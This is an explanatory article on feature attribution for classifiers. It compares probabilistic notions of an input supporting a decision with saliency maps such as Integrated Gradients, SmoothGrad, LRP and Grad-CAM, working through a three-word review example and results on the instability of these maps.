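# The probability that an input supports a classifier's decision, compared with saliency maps and attribution scores

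## What it means for an input to support a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters and credit-scoring systems are classifiers. Many of the most accurate ones are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why a particular email was marked as spam. Researchers have therefore built methods that give each part of the input a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map shows these numbers as a heatmap over an image or a text.

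Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the parts of the input in the same order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, recommends attribution for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but not as a full account of what a model computes.

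A number with a fixed meaning would be better than a saliency map or an attribution score. The obvious candidate is the probability that a given word or patch of pixels supports the decision. People already know how to read probabilities and can often check them against frequencies. But "supports the decision" can mean several things, and the same word in the same review can have a high probability under one meaning and zero under another.

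### From logits to a decision

A component is one part of the input that can receive credit: a token (a word or a piece of one), a pixel, an image region or a table feature. From all the components together, a typical neural classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

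$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives about 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest softmax value. The 0.88 is a probability for the first class given the whole input, and softmax does not divide it among the input's components.

Adding the same amount $c$ to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the factor $e^c$ appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator and cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 7 and 5 give the same 0.88 and 0.12 as logits of 102 and 100. Multiplying every logit by the same number can change the probabilities. For example, doubling logits of 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 raises the first probability from 0.88 to 0.98, though the decision stays the same.

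An attribution method explains a single number, often the logit of the predicted class. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses this logit, and Sarpong and Commey's notation allows it. Suppose an engineer alters a network so that the word "superb" adds 5 to every logit. This changes no probability or decision on any input. But the logit of the predicted class is now 5 higher whenever "superb" appears, and a method that explains that logit will attribute the increase to the word.

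The decision leaves out even more than softmax does. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a working system usually compares a score with a threshold and acts on the result. A lender may grant credit to an applicant with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. Their toy example has three yes-or-no features, all present, and the score

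$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

with a "yes" whenever the score reaches 1. The score here is 22. Taking away $A_3$ cuts it to 2, while taking away either of the others leaves 11, so $A_3$ looks like the most important feature. The Shapley value, a component's average contribution over all orders in which components can be revealed, also puts it first. Yet $A_3$ never changes the decision. The score reaches 1 exactly when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, whatever $A_3$ is.

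### A review with three words

With a smaller classifier, we can count every case. This one checks product reviews for three words. It calls a review positive if the review contains "excellent" or "superb" and does not contain "refund", and negative otherwise. The example review has three components: the presence of "excellent", the presence of "superb", and the absence of "refund". The classifier therefore calls it positive. The third component is easy to overlook because there is no word to highlight.

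The reference distribution is the probability distribution that supplies replacement values for components treated as missing or unknown. Here each word is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the eight possible reviews are equally likely.

| "excellent" | "superb" | "refund" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | absent | positive (the review at hand) |
| present | absent | absent | positive |
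| absent | present | absent | positive |
| absent | absent | absent | negative |
| present | present | present | negative |
| present | absent | present | negative |
| absent | present | present | negative |
| absent | absent | present | negative |

Three of the eight are positive, so the probability of a positive decision before anyone reads a word is 3/8.

Assuming that words occur independently greatly simplifies the example. One can fill in a missing word while ignoring the known words, or draw it from reviews that contain them. Sarpong and Commey note that these two procedures agree in general only when the input's components are independent. In real reviews, "excellent" presumably appears less often alongside "refund", so the choice of procedure would matter.

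The rule also doesn't determine the logits. A network that implements it could output logits of 2 and 0 for every positive review, or 40 and 0.

### Support as raising a probability

Philosophers of science have worked for decades on what it is for evidence to support a hypothesis. The field is confirmation theory, and Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, describe its central task as understanding how a datum can support a hypothesis that it does not logically entail. The probabilistic answer is short. Evidence $e$ supports hypothesis $h$ if it raises the probability of $h$:

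$$P(h \mid e) > P(h)$$

The hypothesis is that the classifier calls the review positive, and the evidence is that the review contains "excellent". Four rows of the table contain the word, and the classifier calls two of them positive. The evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 3/8 to 1/2, so "excellent" supports the decision.

An input can raise the probability of a decision without making it high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates this distinction with a rare disease: a positive test result can raise the probability of the disease considerably and still leave it low. Similarly, the word "excellent" raises the probability of a positive decision, but a reader who knows only that the word is present should consider that decision no more than 50% likely.

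The support a word gives also depends on what the reader already knows, even when the classifier and the word stay the same. Half of the reviews with "superb" are positive, and so are half of the reviews with both "superb" and "excellent", so "excellent" adds nothing for a reader who has already seen "superb". If the reader has already seen "refund", the probability that the review is positive is zero, and no praise can raise it.

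Evidence that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything, which is an old puzzle in this literature. It applies here because whoever explains a decision has seen the whole review and the classifier follows a fixed rule, so the probability of "positive" is 1 before they ask about "excellent". Some Bayesian philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy respond by asking what a person would have believed had they not known the evidence. A reference distribution does the same job for a classifier by stipulating a state of ignorance, and a claim of support is incomplete without it.

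Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, include this dependence in their definition of the task. They consider an attribution valid only if the distribution behind the data supports it, so using artificial inputs from outside that distribution invalidates the score. They concede that how a model behaves over the entire input space is a different question, but they see little practical use for the answer.

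Philosophers have not agreed on how to measure the amount of support. One can take the difference between the hypothesis's probability with the evidence and its probability without it, or the ratio of the two, or compare how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. These measures can rank the same pieces of evidence differently.

People often read attributions as if they measured evidence of this kind, but *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that a feature's salience, rather than its informativeness, drives explanations. The paper describes a widespread belief, among developers as well as users, that strongly attributed features are informative about the class. In its example, an attribution map for a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be specific to one class. The highlighting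 and the watermark's link to one class together became a story about how attribution reveals what a model has learned.

The usual definition of an attribution does not rule out this reading. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) adopts a version in which an attribution method is any function that takes a model and an input and returns one real number per component, with no reference to probability.

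### Naming an event and a source of randomness

A probability applies to an event that could have turned out otherwise. In the review example, the words are fixed and the rule is known, so the output could not have been different. "The probability that 'excellent' supports the decision" is therefore undefined until someone specifies what varies and which outcome counts as support.

Several things could vary:

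- The other inputs. One keeps "excellent" and draws the other two words from the reference distribution.
- The context. One puts "excellent" into different reviews and asks how often it tips the decision. It does so only where "superb" and "refund" are both absent, which is one context in four.
- The sample. Many methods estimate attributions from a limited number of random changes to the input, and a second run gives somewhat different numbers.
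- The model. The same training procedure, run on slightly different data, might have produced a network that weighs the words differently.

Even with the first option, the other words could come from all reviews, from hotel reviews, or from reviews of about the same length, and the probability can change with that choice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which arithmetic does not solve.

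When there are more than two classes, the outcome must also be specified precisely. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Readers who aren't told which question a heatmap addresses can wrongly conclude that the fur matters to both distinctions or to neither. This problem doesn't arise with two classes, because "not positive" can only mean "negative".

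Most proposals for a probability of support come down to one of four readings.

1. *The decision would hold if one knew only this.* The event is a positive decision, and the unknown words vary; the result is the same-decision probability. When it equals 1, the known components suffice. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features with this property, and Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, had looked for such sets in classifiers built on explicit probabilities. The review has two: "excellent" with no "refund", and "superb" with no "refund". This reading can differ from the third because a class that is common anyway stays probable even after evidence against it.

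2. *The decision would have failed without this.* The event is a change of decision when the component goes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features whose change alters the decision, with no smaller set inside it that would do. In the review, the absence of "refund" is one such set, and the two words of praise together are another. This reading can differ from the first because "superb" stands in for "excellent" when "excellent" goes, however well "excellent" would have served in its place.

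3. *This raises the odds of the class.* Here one compares two probabilities, so the result is a ratio or a difference and need not lie between 0 and 1. Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, use the logarithm of a ratio, which keeps the evidence separate from the base rate of the class. This reading can differ from the second because a word may raise the odds over reviews in general and make no difference to a review that has another word of praise.

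4. *One is confident that the contribution is positive.* The event is that the true attribution lies above zero, and what varies is the sample or the model. A credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, expresses this kind of confidence. It can differ from all the others because one can be nearly certain of a contribution that is tiny.

The readings are easy to confuse because their numbers can coincide. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* also scores each feature by the share of abductive explanations that include it. "Excellent" is in one of the two explanations, so it scores 1/2, which happens to equal the probability of a positive decision for a reader who knows only that the word is present. The absence of "refund" is in both explanations, so it scores 1, but the probability of a positive decision is 3/4 for a reader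 who knows only that "refund" is absent.

A single score per component can also fail to distinguish the first two readings. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare a system that decides "yes" if either of two features is present with one that requires both, and apply each to a case where both are present. Each feature is enough but not necessary in the first system, and necessary but not enough in the second. Shapley values computed on the decision itself are 1/2 for each feature in both systems.

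## How gradients are turned into saliency maps

Most saliency maps for neural networks start from a gradient. The gradient of a score gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. Backpropagation computes all these rates together, working backwards from the output through the layers. One forward and one backward pass are enough for the roughly 150,000 numbers in a small colour photograph.

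A decision has no useful gradient. It jumps from one class to the other at a boundary and stays constant everywhere else, so its rate of change is zero almost everywhere. Gradient methods therefore explain a score. For the review classifier, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if "excellent", "superb" and "refund" are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the score be

$$F(a,b,c) = \min(1,\, a+b)\,(1-c)$$

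The formula gives 1 for the three positive reviews and 0 for the other five. The review at hand is $(1,1,0)$. The formula also gives a score for values between 0 and 1, such as $a = 0.7$. No review has that value, but computing a gradient requires the values in between.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of a class's logit $S_c$ with respect to every pixel of an image. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest of the three gradients in absolute value:

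$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A gradient saliency map gives each pixel the absolute value of the logit's gradient with respect to that pixel's brightness, measured in logits per unit of brightness. The argument for this method starts from a linear classifier, whose weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights. A high value means that a small change in the pixel's brightness moves the logit a lot. Taking the absolute value discards whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the logit.

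They worked with logits because the softmax probability of a class can rise only because the scores of other classes fall. The softmax probability also flattens out when the network is confident. With two classes, its gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits, so at $p = 0.98$ only about 2% of that gradient is left.

In the review, the gradients for "excellent" and "superb" are both 0. The two words' input values add up to 2, but the score caps their sum at 1, so a small change to either value makes no difference. This is called saturation. The gradient for "refund" is −1, so a plain gradient map would highlight only "refund", which isn't in the review. The map is correct about small changes but badly misleading about why the review was classified as positive, because removing both words of praise flips the decision.

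### Multiplying by the input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes with an input, not how much that input contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that produce a capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ after ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, in dollars of final capital per dollar invested, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor had put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested would give contributions of \$105,000 and \$10,000. These add up to the final capital, and the first investment's contribution is larger.

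Gradient times input applies the same multiplication to a network:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The result is a signed number for each component, in the unit of the score. These numbers add up to the score in a linear model without a constant term, but generally not in other models.

A component with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight the ball. In the review, all three components get 0. The words of praise get it because of saturation, and "refund" gets it because $c$ is 0. If the programmer had recorded the absence of "refund" as 1, that component would have had an attribution of 1, with the same classifier and the same review.

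Text needs an extra step. A program stores each token as an index in a vocabulary, and Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, point out that a gradient with respect to an index is meaningless. Token 4,072 is not slightly more of anything than token 4,071. But the network's first step is to replace each index with an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that can vary continuously. One can take the gradient with respect to each of these numbers, multiply it by the number itself and add up the results for each token:

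$$R_t = \sum_d e_{t,d} \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_{t,d}}$$

Here $e_{t,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of token $t$. Kim and colleagues note that positive and negative terms can cancel. A token with terms of 0.8 and −0.8 gets 0, the same score as a token the network ignores. Taking the length of the gradient vector avoids the cancellation, but the length doesn't show whether the token counted for or against the class.

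### Integrated Gradients

Saturation is a problem at the input itself, and gradients elsewhere may still be informative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a fixed "empty" input, to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

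Integrated Gradients takes a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, and returns a signed number for each input component, in the same unit as the output of $F$. The numbers add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the total within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$.

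The baseline is the empty review $(0,0,0)$. Along the line $(t,t,0)$ the score rises until $t = 1/2$ and is flat after that. The gradient for each word of praise is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each gets 1/2. The value of $c$ never changes, so "refund" gets 0.

If the line instead starts from $(0,0,1)$, a review that contains only "refund", its points are $(t,t,1-t)$. The gradient for "excellent" is $t$ until $t = 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, which averages to 1/8, so "excellent" has an attribution of 1/8, as does "superb". The gradient for "refund" is $-\min(1, 2t)$, which averages to −3/4. Since $c$ falls by 1, the absence of "refund" has an attribution of 3/4.

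| Baseline | "excellent" | "superb" | absence of "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,0)$, no words | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $(0,0,1)$, only "refund" | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

Whether the absence of "refund" counts depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal, such as a black image. Both baselines here score exactly zero. An empty review fits "no signal" more naturally, but it can't show that a missing word matters, because the word is missing from the baseline too. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no actual word, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

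Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, a blurred image and samples from the training data. With samples, one computes the attributions from each baseline and averages them. If all eight reviews serve as baselines, "excellent" and "superb" each get 5/64 and the absence of "refund" gets 15/32. These add up to 5/8, which is this review's score of 1 minus the average score of 3/8.

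### The path between baseline and input

The straight line is also a choice, and other paths from $(0,0,1)$ satisfy completeness too but can give different attributions. If both words of praise are added before "refund" is removed, the score stays at 0 until the last step, so the absence of "refund" gets all the credit. If "refund" is removed first, the words of praise get 1/2 each and the absence of "refund" gets nothing.

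Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path by appealing to symmetry. If swapping two components never changes the function's output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal attributions, and among single paths only the straight line guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and instead prove uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. These results support using the straight line from a given baseline, but don't establish which baseline to use.

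The attributions also depend on scores that no real review can have. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\min(1, a+b) - c)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, agrees with $F$ on all eight reviews. But from $(0,0,1)$ Integrated Gradients gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 instead of 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4, because the two functions differ at the scores in between.

For images, the line from a black baseline gives black pixels no credit and passes through unnaturally dark pictures on which the network's gradients may be unreliable. Several groups have therefore used generative models that make images from random noise in small steps. Running such a model backwards from a photograph produces a noise image to use as the baseline and a curved path of intermediate images. These groups reported large improvements over the black baseline, but they changed the baseline and the path together.

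Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested the two changes separately in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* When both ends of the path are fixed, completeness fixes the total attribution, so bending the path can only move credit between pixels, and only where those pixels interact in the network. Their experiments used three image datasets, two classifiers and nine quality measures. One dataset had no object outlines, which left 48 comparisons for each pair of methods.

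Kavak and Wachinger first kept the generative model's baseline but replaced its curved path with a straight one. With a diffusion model, the straight path did significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. With a second model, PixelDiT, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. They conclude that curved paths are unnecessary, which is a little strong for PixelDiT. On the five measures of faithfulness (how well a map matches what the network relies on), PixelDiT's curved path did better in 11 of 30 comparisons and the straight path did better in none.

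Giving each photograph a noise baseline that the generative model had made for a different photograph improved the result in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened it in 7. A straight line from plain random noise, which needs no generative model, did better than the full diffusion method in 40 comparisons and worse in none. It did better than PixelDiT in 23 comparisons and worse in 5.

Averaging over 16 noise baselines ranked first on seven of the nine measures. One of these measures tracks the probability of the class as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is better. It was 0.264 for the black baseline, 0.136 for PixelDiT, 0.127 for one noise baseline and 0.090 for 16. Using 16 baselines takes 16 times as many gradient evaluations as using one, but it doesn't require a generative model. The experiments did not include methods that build their paths in an autoencoder's compressed representation,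 so whether averaging over noise baselines also outperforms those methods remains an open question.

### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient for one pixel as they moved from an image to a copy that people could not tell apart from it, and the gradient fluctuated sharply along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the map $M_c$, and averages over many repetitions:

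$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A SmoothGrad map has the same unit as the maps it averages. *SmoothGrad* reports the best-looking maps when the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and little change beyond 50 samples. The maps were judged by eye because there was no known correct answer, so the results show that the maps look cleaner, not that they describe the network better. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of a SmoothGrad map to this effect.

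SmoothGrad does little to reduce the effect of saturation in the review. With 20% noise, $a + b$ falls below 1 in only about one draw in 5,000, so the words of praise still have saliency scores near zero.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, from the output back to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the shares, called relevance, to add up to the score in every layer. In their basic rule, neuron $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ back to the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each one contributed:

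$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. The relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the relevances it receives. LRP needs the network's weights and activations, and it returns a signed number for each component, in the same unit as the score. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that a word's relevance counts for or against one particular class, and that each class has its own set of relevances.

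Conservation alone does not determine the relevance scores. Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves relevance but assigns every component the same sign as the prediction, so no component can count as evidence against that prediction.

In the review example, the relevance of each word depends on whether the rule also assigns relevance to biases, the constants added to neurons' inputs. If the network computes the ReLU version of the score, $\min(1, a+b)$, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, the two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 for this review and receive relevances of 2 and −1. The absence of "refund" receives 0, because its activation is 0. The neuron with relevance 2 passes 1 to each word of praise. The other neuron has a bias of −1. If the two words split its relevance and the bias receives none, each word ends with 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Under a common variant, the ε-rule,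 the bias also receives a share, so each word receives −1 from this neuron and ends with 0, while the bias receives the entire score.

This second result matches gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity and the small constant ε, which prevents division by zero, is negligible. Sundararajan and colleagues object more broadly that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Integrated Gradients gives such networks the same attributions because it depends only on the function they compute, not on how they compute it.

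Conservation is also harder to maintain in transformers, the design behind current language models and many image classifiers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) traces the difficulty to attention, which mixes information between tokens, and layer normalisation, which rescales it. Both depend on the input in complicated ways. Some newer rules treat the attention weights and rescaling factors as constants, while another also sends relevance back through the attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) warns that such rules rely on linear approximations, which can introduce errors where activations interact. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that conservation also fails if one ignores the relevance of positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position.

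A saliency map may not show that conservation has failed. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) extended existing LRP rules in the obvious way to five image transformers that reduce resolution in stages. Relevance either vanished deep in the network or grew several times over. The maps still located the objects well, because a map whose values sum to zero still has a highest point. *HiLRP* restored a bounded decomposition with one rule for each of four basic kinds of operation.

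### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that shows where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last of these layers, where the patterns are often parts of objects. They average the gradient of the logit $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, and use the averages as weights:

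$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in two of the networks studied in the Grad-CAM paper. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which creates the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture. The grid's values are in logits, because they come from multiplying gradients of the logit by activations, but they do not generally add up to the logit. The ReLU also sets negative values, which count against the class, to zero.

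Grad-CAM does not work on the review classifier, which has no grid of positions. It also fails on some newer image networks, such as EfficientViT, which lacks a suitable final feature map. When Nishankar and colleagues tested it on that network, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the object less often than a random point would have.

### Why scaling a map to the range 0 to 1 does not make it a probability

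Heatmap software needs numbers in a fixed range. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the map almost black. When comparing two classes, they scale the maps to between 0 and 1. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* scales LRP maps of tissue images to between −1 and 1. *LIG* (2026) divides Integrated Gradients scores by their total so that they sum to 1.

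Rescaling the attributions 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4 so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 gives "excellent" a value of 0, even though a review that contains it has a 1/2 chance of being positive. The highest component gets a 1 in every rescaled map, however weak the evidence. For example, a network with logits of 2 and 0 gives its chosen class a probability of 0.88. Dividing all its logits by ten lowers that probability to 0.55, but it also divides every gradient of a logit by ten, so the rescaled heatmap stays the same.

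A different problem with dividing by the total is that the shares can be negative. In a chemistry example from Sundararajan and colleagues, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the network's score for a molecule and all other pairs for −3%.

Attributions need not be probabilities of anything, even when the score is a probability and every attribution lies between 0 and 1. When all eight reviews served as baselines, the attributions added up to 5/8, the rise in the probability of a positive decision from 3/8 to 1. The attribution to the absence of "refund" was 15/32. Learning that "refund" is absent raises the probability by 3/8 for a reader who knows nothing else, and by 1/2 for a reader who has already seen both words of praise. The attribution falls between these two values because it is an average over points on eight straight lines, and most of those points are not reviews. Unlike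 a probability, it cannot be checked by counting how often some event occurs, because it does not correspond to any event.

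## Why gradient-based maps are unstable

A gradient-based map can change greatly while the classifier's decision stays the same. It can also barely change when researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. Most of the evidence for both problems dates from 2017 to 2020. The problems have different causes, so a method can have one without the other.

### Tiny changes to the input

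Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested a small convolutional network on 512 photographs it had classified correctly, all from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see, and recomputed the maps. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that compares activations with those for a reference input. The network gave every photograph the same label as before, with about the same confidence.

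Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from an image of this size would share about 2% of their pixels, so the maps kept some of their content. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that random noise mainly changed local patches and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The result therefore matters most to someone who reads a map pixel by pixel. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately change explanations without changing the decision.

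The mechanism is curvature. Let $S$ be the score and $\delta$ a small change to the input $x$. The score changes by about $\nabla S(x)\cdot\delta$, and the gradient changes by about

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The Hessian $H$ contains the rate at which each component of the gradient changes with each input feature. A small change $\delta$ in the input can alter the gradient a lot while barely changing the score, because to first order the gradient changes by $H\delta$ and the score changes by the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the map is the same for every input.

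Ghorbani and colleagues work through a single neuron with weights $w$ and activation function $q$, so that $S = q(w\cdot x)$. The gradient is $q'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and it changes by about

$$q''(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot\delta)\,w$$

The factor $q''$ is the curvature of the activation function. The factor $w\cdot\delta$ is a sum over all pixels, so many tiny changes can add up in a large image. This is consistent with the finding that maps for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, were less fragile than those for ImageNet.

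A single neuron explains only part of the result, because its gradient always points along $w$. A small change to the input can make the map stronger or weaker but can't reorder the pixels. Reordering requires several neurons with different weights, whose contributions change separately.

In a ReLU network, the logit is a piecewise linear function of the input, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. The gradient of the review classifier's score, $\min(1, a+b)(1-c)$, also jumps where $a + b = 1$. At the input $(0.49, 0.49, 0)$ the gradients are 1, 1 and −0.98, and a plain gradient map gives the three components almost equal weight. At $(0.51, 0.51, 0)$ they are 0, 0 and −1, and the map highlights only "refund", although the score has risen only from 0.98 to 1. No review has these values, but pixels and embeddings do vary this finely.

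Integrated Gradients attributions barely change across the crease. With the empty review as the baseline, each word of praise gets 0.49 at the first input and 0.50 at the second, because the method averages gradients over the whole line from the baseline to the input, and completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in score. Ghorbani and colleagues found Integrated Gradients the hardest to disturb of the methods they tested, though the overlap under random noise was still below 30%.

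The real review, $(1,1,0)$, is far from the crease, so small changes to it do not alter its plain gradient map. But the map assigns no credit to either word of praise.

### Shifting every input by a constant

A programmer can store the brightness of a pixel as a number from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. The picture is the same, and a network can compensate exactly for the difference. A neuron in the first layer computes $w\cdot x + b$. If every input has a constant $m$ added to it, changing the bias from $b$ to $b - w\cdot m$ restores the old value:

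$$w\cdot(x+m) + b - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b$$

Everything after the first layer then stays the same, including the decision. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) used this construction on a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

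The plain gradient was identical in the two versions. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, was also identical. Gradient times input changed, since multiplying by $x + m$ instead of $x$ adds $m$ times the gradient. LRP changed too, as did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. SmoothGrad changed only when the method it averaged did.

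The review classifier has the same problem. Suppose a programmer records a present word as 0 and an absent one as −1, instead of 1 and 0. The attributions for "excellent", "superb" and the absence of "refund", in that order, become:

| Method | Present = 1, absent = 0 | Present = 0, absent = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from all zeros | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

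In the second coding, a baseline of all zeros is a review that contains all three words. It differs from the input review only in the word "refund", so the absence of "refund" receives all the attribution. In the shifted digits, zero also changes meaning, from black to white. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a different baseline, and its result is correct for that comparison.

The remedy is to move the baseline with the data. Kindermans and colleagues tried a baseline that filled the image with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, and it gave identical maps under the uniform shift. It failed when they shifted the images by a checkered pattern, because a single value can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would have given identical maps, since every point on the line from baseline to input would have shifted by that pattern.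 Users of Integrated Gradients should therefore specify what the baseline depicts, such as a black image or an empty review, and work out its numbers from that. Gradient times input has no baseline to move, so its results depend on which input value the programmer represented as zero.

### Adding the same function to every logit

If an engineer makes "superb" add 5 to every logit, the attributions change but the probabilities don't. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalize this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit of class $i$, and add any function $g(x)$ of the input to all the logits. For a given input, $g(x)$ is the same number for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable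 function, the new gradient can be any vector at a given input. Two networks can therefore give the same probabilities for every input and have entirely different gradient maps.

The gradient of the log-probability doesn't have this defect. It equals

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j\,\nabla f_j$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient adds $\nabla g - \sum_j p_j \nabla g$ to this expression, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

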